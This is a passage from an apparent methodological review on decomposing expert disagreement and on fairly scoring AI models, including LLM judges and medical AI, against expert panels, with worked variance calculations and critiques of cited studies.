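In the first round, A is 0.4 above B on patient 1 but only 0.1 above B on patient 2. They may see patient 1 differently, or one of them may have made a one-off error, and the first round can't show which. Hardy and Kim (2026) face the same limit in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, where they split up the errors of language models that rate school lessons and report the highest-level interaction and the leftover noise as one figure.

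The second round makes the split possible:

1. **Noise.** Every answer changed by 0.1. Half the squared change is 0.005, which is the noise variance.
2. **Particular views.** Averaged over both rounds, A is 0.3 above B on patient 1 and 0.1 above B on patient 2. These gaps differ by 0.2. The expected square of that difference is four times the variance of particular views plus twice the noise variance. Setting this equal to 0.04 gives 0.0075 for particular views.
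3. **Offsets.** The average gap is also 0.2. Its expected square is twice the offset variance, plus the variance of particular views, plus half the noise variance. Setting this equal to 0.04 gives 0.015 for offsets.

The pool variance is then 0.0275, and noise makes up 18% of it. Eight judgments are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the arithmetic is the same for thousands. A large study with only one round would give 0.015 for offsets and 0.0125 for the sum of particular views and noise.

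### Experts who judge the same case twice

The second round has to come late enough that the experts have forgotten their first answers. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators re-rated some of their images after five months. The rank correlation between an annotator's old and new ratings was 0.788. This was significantly higher than the correlation between different annotators, but some of the apparent disagreement between annotators still came from their own inconsistency.

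Over several months, though, people can also change their minds systematically. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes one expert who twice divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment does in the story. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places both times but gave the segments different labels. The two sequences of labels were similar but offset by one step. Under the four-part model, this shift would count as momentary noise, although it looks more like a change of interpretation.

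Researchers can also ask experts whether they stand by an answer. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from the other in 500 pairs, and explained their labels. Two months later they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. After the researchers removed the labels that annotators had rejected on reviewing their own work, an average of 1.50 different labels per pair remained. Peer review reduced this to 1.28. Some of the disagreement was therefore error by the annotators' own standards, but some remained after peer review.

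Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these reviews to estimate where the disagreement came from. On the model's log-odds scale, the variance was 1.16 between reviewers, 0.94 between sentence pairs and 0.23 between particular pairings of author and reviewer. They concluded that the data fit individual truths better than a single shared one. That conclusion seems too strong to me for reviews by four people, because the largest component measures how readily each reviewer accepts any label, which may only reflect strictness, and the variance between sentence pairs is almost as large.

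Chew and colleagues also warn that stable patterns of agreement do not prove that several answers are legitimate. Two annotators may agree because they share a bad shortcut, such as judging sentences by how many words they have in common, or the annotators may split into a group of experts and a group of novices. Repeat judgments can separate settled views from momentary noise, but a settled view can still be wrong, as when an ophthalmologist misreads the same kind of scan every time.

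### Adding model uncertainty

A model that predicts an expert's next judgment must also allow for its own uncertainty about the pool mean. By the law of total variance, the variance of the next judgment is the average variance around the pool mean plus the variance of the model's beliefs about that mean. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, writes this as

**total variance = within-expert noise + between-expert disagreement + model uncertainty**

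Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a pool mean of 0.3 and a pool mean of 0.5, and the pool variance is 0.124 either way. Model uncertainty adds 0.01, so the total variance is 0.134.

More labels improve the estimate of the pool mean. With no other information, model uncertainty is about v/n after n experts' labels, which is 0.025 after five and 0.0025 after fifty. The next expert still differs from the pool mean by as much as before, so v stays at 0.124.

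Repeat judgments are useful for measuring noise, but adding new experts gives a better estimate of the pool mean. With the variances from the example of A and B, ten experts who each judge a patient once leave a variance of 0.00275 in the estimated mean. Two experts who each judge the patient five times leave 0.01175, over four times as much, because repetition averages out each expert's noise but not the differences between experts.

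### A language model judging dice and sentence pairs

Companies increasingly use language models to grade material that experts would otherwise grade, and send only some cases to people. They commonly send the cases where the model's total uncertainty is highest. Lail argues that this wastes expert time on cases where the model already predicts that experts will disagree, and proposes sending cases where the uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

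In Lail's method, the judge predicts how the experts' votes will split, and the prediction counts as a number of imaginary votes set by a regression on existing labels. Any real votes are added to the imaginary ones. Suppose the prediction is 50–50 and worth five votes. The expected squared error of the estimated shares is then 0.083 for a case with no real votes and 0.031 for a case with ten, split five to five. Total uncertainty, measured by entropy, is the same for both cases, but another label would provide more information about the first.

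Lail first tested the method on 500 three-sided dice with known odds. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read descriptions ranging from uninformative to detailed and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The method then used up to ten real rolls per die. The table gives rank correlations with the true values.

| Estimate | With true disagreement | With the prediction's true error |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | **0.45** | −0.12 |
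| Ignorance | 0.08 | **0.66** |

As the number of rolls grew, estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true 0.892. The judge's stated confidence was useless, averaging 91 out of 100 for dice with no description and 15 for those with the most detailed descriptions, even though its predictions for those dice were almost perfect.

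The dice test has known odds and no experts, so the "disagreement" is only the randomness of the rolls. The test shows that the method can separate ignorance from chance, but not whether any disagreement is legitimate.

The second test used 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. Lail used half of each pair's 100 votes to fit the method and supply new labels, and the other half to measure error. Each rule chose a tenth of the pairs for extra labels. Each rule's score is the total reduction in Manhattan distance between the estimated and actual vote shares.

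| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | **15.0** |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Highest expected gain from one more label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, but total uncertainty did no better than chance. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as the full method. The regression's estimate of the judge's trustworthiness was about the same for every pair, so the pairs differed in ignorance mainly because they had different numbers of labels. Lail had also planned to test ranking by the expected gain from one more label as the main comparison, and the advantage of that ranking over total uncertainty could be due to chance. The case for separating ignorance from disagreement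 is sound in theory, but a convincing test of this method needs data on which the judge is much more trustworthy in some cases than in others.

Lail does not try to separate within-expert noise from between-expert disagreement. They cannot be separated when each annotator labels a case only once, and the method requires only their sum.

### Expert votes in medical AI

In *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026) use expert disagreement to help medical AI flag its likely mistakes. They train several copies of a network on the official labels and measure model uncertainty by how much the copies' predictions vary. To measure disagreement, they then fine-tune the copies on experts' vote shares and average p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no answer with probability p. The separate estimates fit the sea-ice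 finding that disagreement and model error need different measures, but the researchers add the two together to decide what a person should check.

To test the flags, they removed the most uncertain cases, or pixels in the image-outlining tasks, and measured performance on the rest. The scores below are shortfalls from perfect flagging, in thousandths, so lower is better.

| Dataset and task | Best method without expert votes | Trained on expert votes | Reduction |
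|---|---|---|---|
| BloodyWell, clumping in blood samples | 4.00 | 2.18 | 46% |
| LIDC-IDRI, lung nodules in CT scans | 2.63 | 2.44 | 7% |
| RIGA, parts of the optic nerve in eye photographs | 9.72 | 6.45 | 34% |
| PubMedQA, medical research questions | 110.32 | 100.85 | 9% |

Khalin and colleagues report gains of 50% on BloodyWell and 49% on RIGA over the second-best method. Those figures compare their method with a version of it that lacks expert votes, but another method without expert votes did better than that version on both datasets. The gains over the second-best method are therefore smaller than reported, though still large.

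The study treats all expert disagreement as irreducible ambiguity in the cases, but its results cast doubt on this. BloodyWell has six experts and a known right answer for each image. When the researchers used the votes directly, the most accurate expert's votes scored 2.49 and all six experts' votes scored 2.37, but the votes of the three most accurate experts did best. If the experts disagreed only because the images were ambiguous, leaving out the less accurate ones should not have helped, so some of the disagreement was probably error. The researchers ranked the experts on the whole dataset, including the test images, which may exaggerate the advantage of the best three.

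### Psychiatrists rating chatbot replies

Many judgments have no answer key. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated every reply on eight five-point scales, including empathy, potential harm and how clearly the reply explained the chatbot's limits.

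Agreement was poor. The intraclass correlation, the variance of the case value divided by the total variance of all four parts, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales. A common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor. A low value shows that differences between replies account for little of the variance, but it doesn't show whether the rest comes from offsets, particular views or noise.

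On the scale for the chatbot's limits, much of the disagreement was an offset between the psychiatrists' average scores, which were 3.8 for psychiatrist A and 2.1 for psychiatrist C. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which zero means chance-level agreement, was −0.203. A large offset can make alpha negative by itself, but Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low. They also note that C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A rated 4, but this is close to C's rate for all replies, which was 92%.

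The interviews explain the offset. C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. More generally, A put avoiding harm first, B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent but incompatible clinical approaches rather than measurement error.

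This is persuasive for the offset, because momentary noise would mostly average out over 360 replies and C could state the rule behind the low marks. The interviews are weaker evidence about individual ratings. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody knows how consistent they were. The interviews also took place after the ratings, and people can give a coherent reason for an answer they reached in some other way.

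A coherent approach can still be wrong. B's concern that a cold reply makes people close the chat is a claim about user behavior, which a follow-up study could disprove. A and C may disagree partly because they interpreted the scale differently. Splitting it into two questions, whether the reply discloses that it comes from an AI and whether it needs to, would help to find out. The answer to the first can be checked, but disagreement about the second may be partly about values, and no outcome would settle that part.

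### Forecasts that can be checked

Company earnings are easier, because the true figure eventually arrives. de Silva and Thesmar (2021), in *Noise in Expectations*, used it to measure the errors in stock analysts' forecasts for US firms:

1. They trained one model to predict earnings from public data and another to predict the analysts' median forecast from the same data. The average squared difference between the two predictions is the analysts' *bias*.
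2. They subtracted the predictions from the actual earnings and forecasts. What remains of the forecasts is private information plus noise, and what remains of the earnings is private information plus surprises.
3. Noise has nothing to do with earnings, so the covariance of the two remainders measures the analysts' *information advantage*. The variance of the forecast remainder minus this covariance is the *noise*.

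The table averages the results of seven machine-learning methods, as percentages of the average squared earnings per share, after scaling by share price.

| Forecast horizon | Information advantage | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Two years | 4.6% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Three years | 5.6% | 12.6% | 8.7% |

Fewer firms have three-year forecasts, but bias and noise also rose with the horizon among firms that had forecasts at all three horizons. In the published version, de Silva and Thesmar (2024) still find this rise but now find that the information advantage decays rapidly. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying Noise in Survey Expectations*, apply a different method to professional forecasters and attribute 10–30% of the mean squared error to noise.

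Noise fell when more analysts covered a firm. For three-year forecasts, de Silva and Thesmar estimate that it would fall from 6.5% with one analyst to 3.2% with infinitely many. The remaining noise suggests that analysts share some of their errors.

Even with known outcomes, this method does not recover all four parts of a judgment. It uses the median forecast, so it cannot separate one analyst's offset from another's. It would also count analysts' long-held theory about a firm as noise if the theory was unrelated to both the public data and the firm's earnings. Outcomes show how wrong the forecasts were, but measuring how much of the error was momentary would require repeat forecasts from the same information.

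An outcome also measures error only if it is what the experts were judging. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied hotline workers who decide whether a report of child abuse needs investigation. The recorded outcome was whether the child later went into foster care, but a child can be in danger and get other help instead, so a worker who flagged such a child would look wrong in the data. The researchers therefore trained their model on the workers' decisions in cases where the researchers inferred that the workers would agree, and on the outcome in all other cases. They warn that the workers may agree because of a shared bias, which the data alone cannot rule out.

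## How to score a model when the experts disagree

Researchers who test AI in medicine and other fields often conclude that a model matches or beats human experts. That conclusion can depend on the test target, which might be one expert's answer, a panel's average or majority vote, or a later outcome. The same predictions can score better than the experts' on one target and worse on another.

### How a model can beat every expert

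Suppose researchers test how well a model predicts the answer of a *fresh expert*, another member of the pool chosen at random. The fresh expert's answer has variance v around the pool mean, so a model that predicts the mean exactly has an expected loss of v. If one expert's own answer is used as the prediction instead, the expected loss is 2v, because the two answers are independent and each has variance v, so their difference has variance v + v.

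If the target is the average of K other experts, it has variance v/K around the mean. The model's expected loss falls to v/K, but the expert's falls only to v + v/K. With the running case's variance of 0.124:

| Target | Model that predicts the pool mean | One expert |
|---|---|---|
| One other expert | 0.124 | 0.248 |
| Average of 5 others | 0.025 | 0.149 |
| Average of 20 others | 0.006 | 0.130 |

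With K experts on the panel, the expert's loss is K + 1 times the model's. Enlarging the panel from one expert to 20 therefore increases the model's advantage from twofold to 21-fold, although the model is the same.

The model also has a lower expected loss than each ophthalmologist. When scored against a new expert's answer, an answer of 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.164, and an answer of 1.0 has 0.484. Only an expert who always answered with the pool mean could tie with the model. Yet the model may have learned nothing about eyes beyond what specialists say on average. If the expert who answered 1.0 is right, having spotted an early sign of disease that most of the others overlook, that expert still gets the worst score on the panel.

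### What a fair comparison needs

The model and the expert should be scored against the same panel, which should not include that expert. The usual method is *leave-one-out*, which removes one expert and scores both that expert and the model against the rest. Researchers with three experts per case sometimes score the model against all three but each expert against the other two. If the model and a typical expert both have an expected squared distance of v from the pool mean, the model's expected loss is v + v/3 and the expert's is v + v/2. The model's loss is then 11% lower only because its panel is larger.

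Leaving the expert on the panel causes the opposite error, because the expert's own answer pulls the average toward itself. The expected loss falls to v − v/K, which is 0.099 with five experts.

A model trained on many experts' judgments also has an advantage over anyone working alone, so it is more informative to compare it with the average of J experts, whose expected squared distance from the pool mean is v/J. A model whose squared distance from the pool mean is d² matches the average of v/d² experts. If the model is typically off by 0.1, it predicts the pool mean about as well as the average of 12 ophthalmologists. Unlike the ratio in the table, v/d² does not depend on the size of the test panel.

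None of this shows whether the pool is right, because that requires comparing it with a real outcome. Hardy and Kim had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with estimates of how much each teacher's students had learned over the year. Models that agreed more with the observers did not agree more with the learning gains, and in many cases agreed less. Combining the models worsened agreement with the learning gains. The learning estimates are noisy and cover a whole year of teaching, so even a good rating of one lesson would predict them only weakly. Still, testing against the observers alone would have favoured the wrong models.

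### The best attainable score

When experts choose between classes, their disagreement limits how often any model can agree with them. If 70% of the pool would answer "no" to a question, a model that predicts "no" agrees with a new expert from the pool 70% of the time, and no other fixed prediction does better. For numerical judgments, the corresponding limit is the error floor in the sea-ice study.

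Experts themselves do not reach this limit. Two random experts agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. The figures rise when the target is a majority vote:

| Target | Model that always gives the pool's top answer | One expert |
|---|---|---|
| One fresh expert | 70% | 58% |
| Majority of 3 others | 78% | 61% |
| Majority of 5 others | 84% | 63% |
| Majority of the whole pool | 100% | 70% |

A model's highest possible rate of agreement with a new expert is the share of experts who give the most common answer, averaged over the dataset. Small panels overestimate this limit because chance inflates the majority's share. Panels of five have an average majority share of 75% when drawn from a pool split 70–30, and 69% when drawn from an evenly split pool.

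The rate R at which pairs of experts agree does not have this bias, and it gives a range for the limit. On any case, the chance that two experts agree is the sum of the squared vote shares, which is at least the square of the top share and at most the top share itself. Averaging over cases therefore puts the limit between R and √R.

Researchers sometimes treat R itself as the limit. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes the suggestion that if experienced dermatologists disagree about 10% of an image, it may be unreasonable to expect an algorithm to match more than 90% of any reference outline. By the calculation above, the limit could be as high as 95% against a single dermatologist, and higher against a combined outline.

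A model can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with one another without having better judgment. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), eight language models graded answers to five clinical tasks. On three of the tasks, the best model for that task agreed with physicians at least as often as they agreed with one another. On one of these three, the model scored 82% and the physicians 77%. When physicians agree with one another 77% of the time, a model that always gives the most popular grade could agree with a single physician up to 88% of the time.

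Choosing the best of eight models for each task also favours the models. On one of the three tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68% and the physicians 67%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 scored only 28–30%. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks.

The experts' agreement can also be too low to serve as a standard. For *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled 90 items from an astronomy study. Their Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.17. Every model agreed with the professional team slightly more than the non-expert did. Two leading models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but that may only reflect shared labelling habits.

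### Results by level of agreement

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that contested cases hide the difference between strong and weak performers. They model an expert as a biased coin. If 60% of experts give the majority answer to a yes-or-no question, another expert matches it with probability 0.6, and someone guessing at random matches it with probability 0.5. The expert therefore leads the guesser by 10 percentage points on such cases, compared with 50 points on unanimous ones.

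The test used 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Five radiologists set the reference answer by majority vote, and three others provided the human scores. The table gives accuracy for those three radiologists and for Gemini 3, which Google has since replaced.

| Finding | Panel agreement | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
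| | 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| | 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 66% | 63% |
| | 4 of 5 | 196 | 79% | 72% |
| | 5 of 5 | 162 | 98% | 91% |

For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists' overall lead is 21 points, but it grows from 5 points on the most contested X-rays to 26 on those where the panel was unanimous.

The result for enlarged hearts is less convincing. Elangovan and colleagues stress that the radiologists and the model have almost equal F1 scores overall (0.68 and 0.66) but not on the unanimous X-rays (0.70 and 0.35). Only about six of those 162 X-rays show an enlarged heart, so a few images determine the F1 gap. The gap in accuracy is 7 points whether four or five panel members agree.

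F1 also depends on how common the finding is. By their formula, an expert who matches the majority 90% of the time has an expected F1 of 0.90 if 50% of cases are positive, 0.64 if 10% are, and 0.15 if 1% are. Comparing F1 between levels of agreement can therefore confuse the effect of disagreement with that of prevalence.

Their test on about 200,000 mammograms has a different weakness. It had no independent doctor to compare with the AI, so the researchers picked the comparison doctor's answer from the same labels that had set the reference. On cases where the doctors agreed, this simulated doctor was therefore certain to score 100%, and the AI trailed by 42 points.

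Elangovan and colleagues also go too far when they say that 60% agreement implies an expected accuracy of 60% for people and machines alike. That holds for anyone who answers like a random expert, but a model that reliably gives the pool's top answer can do better. They cite a study by Richie and colleagues in which models had an F1 of 67% and humans 57%, and suggest that chance could explain the gap. The table of attainable scores shows how a model could gain such a lead without chance.

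Contested cases are still useful for testing. On a case that splits the pool evenly, a model that predicts 50–50 has an average log loss of 0.69, while one that is 99% sure of either answer has 2.31. Scoring against a majority label hides this difference, so it makes sense to report contested cases separately and score them against the vote shares, though Elangovan and colleagues doubt that such scoring would help.

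### Skin conditions without a certain diagnosis

Dermatologists often disagree about a photograph, and a biopsy may not resolve the disagreement. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that even examining tissue under a microscope, the usual gold standard, produces only moderate agreement in dermatology.

*A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) scored a system and human clinicians against the combined vote of three dermatologists. It also reported how often each agreed with at least one of the three. Matching at least one dermatologist is much easier. If 70% of dermatologists would give one diagnosis and 30% another, the more popular diagnosis matches the majority of three 78% of the time and at least one of the three 97% of the time. Even the less popular diagnosis matches at least one of them 66% of the time.

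Later work keeps more of the disagreement. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) uses 1,949 test cases and 419 conditions, for which several dermatologists ranked the possible diagnoses. A fixed formula turns their ranks into a weight for each condition. The weights retain diagnoses that a majority label would drop, but they are not measured probabilities, and another formula would give different scores. According to Elangovan and colleagues, Stutz and colleagues found that ignoring such uncertainty leads to overestimates of performance in dermatology.

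Fair comparisons can also exclude many cases. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used leave-one-out scoring, which required three usable reviews per case. Of 716 cases with three reviewers, all three considered the images gradable in 318, and only 78 of these met the study's other requirements. The 78 had more possible diagnoses and lower confidence than the 240 left out, so the scores come from unusually hard cases.

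### Calibration against majority labels

Majority labels also distort measures of calibration. Suppose 70% of the pool would say "no" on each of many cases. The table shows a model's stated probability of "no" minus the frequency of "no" in the test, in percentage points.

| Stated probability | Against one fresh expert | Against the majority of 5 | Against the whole pool's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
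| 70% | 0 | −14 | −30 |
| 84% | +14 | 0 | −16 |
| 100% | +30 | +16 | 0 |

Each row is perfectly calibrated against one target. The model that predicts exactly how experts split looks underconfident when scored against majority labels, but raising its confidence to match those labels would make it worse at predicting experts' answers. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) makes this argument.

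*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) simulates dermatologists using published rates of agreement. When the majority diagnosis is melanoma, a simulated dermatologist diagnoses melanoma 73% of the time and a harmless mole 14% of the time. A model calibrated to the majority would give melanoma a probability close to 100% in these cases, even though about one dermatologist in seven would send the patient home.

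Testing calibration against individual votes fixes this problem, but a model that predicts the same overall frequency for every case still passes. *Same Target, Different Basins* trained an image classifier on votes shuffled between images. It was right only 12% of the time, close to chance for ten classes, but its calibration error was 0.029, less than half the 0.070 of a network trained on majority labels. The shuffled network did much worse on log loss against the votes, at 2.30 compared with 0.73 for the network trained on majority labels.

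A report should therefore give both a proper score, such as log loss or squared loss, and calibration, each measured against the individual votes. Subtracting the part of the loss that depends only on the experts leaves the part that a better model could still remove.

### More cases or more experts per case

Test designers must decide how to divide a budget between cases and judgments. Suppose each case costs a to obtain and each judgment costs b, and the aim is to estimate an average score, such as the difference between two models' squared losses. Let A be the variance of the score's expected value between cases, and B the variance between judgments of the same case. With n cases and K independent judgments of each, the average has variance (A + B/K)/n, and the test costs n(a + bK). Multiplying the two removes n:

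variance × cost = (A + B/K)(a + bK) = Aa + Bb + AbK + Ba/K

Only the last two terms depend on K. Their slope, Ab − Ba/K², is zero at

**K = √(Ba / (Ab))**

For example, suppose a retinal scan costs $20 to obtain and $5 to grade, A is 0.01 and B is 0.04. The best K is √(0.04 × 20 / (0.01 × 5)), which is 4. A budget of $10,000 then gives these results:

| Experts per case | Cases | Standard error of the average |
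|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.0112 |
| 2 | 333 | 0.0095 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.0089 |
| 10 | 142 | 0.0099 |
| 20 | 83 | 0.0120 |

A K close to the best one works almost as well. If cases are free, the formula gives zero, so the best K is the minimum, one judgment per case.

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove a similar result for finding the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers with a large budget. They assume that each case has a correct label and that annotators choose it more than half the time. If annotators are right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time, which multiplies the expected gap between the classifiers' scores by 1.32. Spending the same labels on three times as many cases instead multiplies the ratio of the gap to its noise by about √3, or 1.73. One label per case is therefore better, unless unlabelled cases are expensive or the label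 errors systematically favour the worse classifier.

Scoring a model on more cases does not remove the bias from its score. A model that predicts the pool mean perfectly, scored against averages of five experts, still has an average loss of v/K = 0.025 after a million cases like the running one. Correcting this bias requires an estimate of v, and so at least two judgments on some cases. The v/K term cancels when researchers subtract one model's squared loss from another's on the same panels, so one judgment per case can be enough to rank two models but not to measure how good either is.

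For other scores, the bias may not cancel. Suppose the pool splits 60–40 on every case. Model 1 correctly predicts 60–40, and model 2 predicts 100–0. The table shows their expected Manhattan distances from the panel's vote shares.

| Votes per case | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Whole pool | 0 | 0.80 |

With one vote per case, the wrong model wins, and adding cases only makes its victory more certain.

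### Experiments on the number of raters

Simulations also suggest that the best split depends on the score. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated raters whose answers followed patterns in real datasets. They looked for the smallest number of ratings with which a significance test could distinguish a model that answered like the raters from one whose answers were 30% noise.

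| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Raters per case | Manhattan distance: total ratings | Raters per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive content | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 classes | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 classes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Accuracy, which here means agreement between majority votes, mostly favoured many cases with one rater each, while distance from the vote shares favoured many raters per case. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five raters per case are often too few. They report that about 1,000 ratings can be enough, often with more than ten raters per case.

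There are reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. A thousand ratings with 140 raters per case cover only seven cases, and the last row of the table corresponds to a single tweet. So few cases may be enough in a simulation that adds the same kind of noise everywhere, but seven comments cannot represent the range of what people write online. The simulated models also gave as many answers per case as there were raters, so part of the benefit came from measuring the models better. A model that states its probabilities directly does not need repeated answers. By another criterion, the width of the confidence interval, the best number of raters for Manhattan distance was between one and eight.

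*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern for numerical ratings. Adding raters helped most when the score was the average error, while adding cases helped most when the score was the share of cases on which one model beat the other. Extra raters add less to the second score because small changes in a panel's average often don't change which model wins a case. With 1,000 cases, a reliable comparison of average errors needed at least 25 raters per case.

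Both studies treat every rating as independent, although real raters usually judge many cases. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tracks who gave each rating. In the toxicity data, the same raters judged batches of 20 comments, and accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed to compare accuracy from 500 to 2,500. A strict rater is strict on every comment in the batch, so the total number of experts matters as well as the number per case.

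### What to report

Readers can check a comparison between a model and experts if the report gives:

- the number of experts per case, the total number of experts, and how the researchers assigned cases to them;
- the rule for combining judgments, including the treatment of ties and discarded cases;
- the average pool variance v or, for votes, the chance that two experts disagree, with the number of cases behind the estimate;
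- the loss both before and after the v/K correction (for example, 0.045 and 0.020 for panels of five with v = 0.124);
- the experts' own scores against the same panels, and scores against a real outcome if one exists;
- all of these scores at each level of disagreement, with the number of cases and the share of positive cases at each level.
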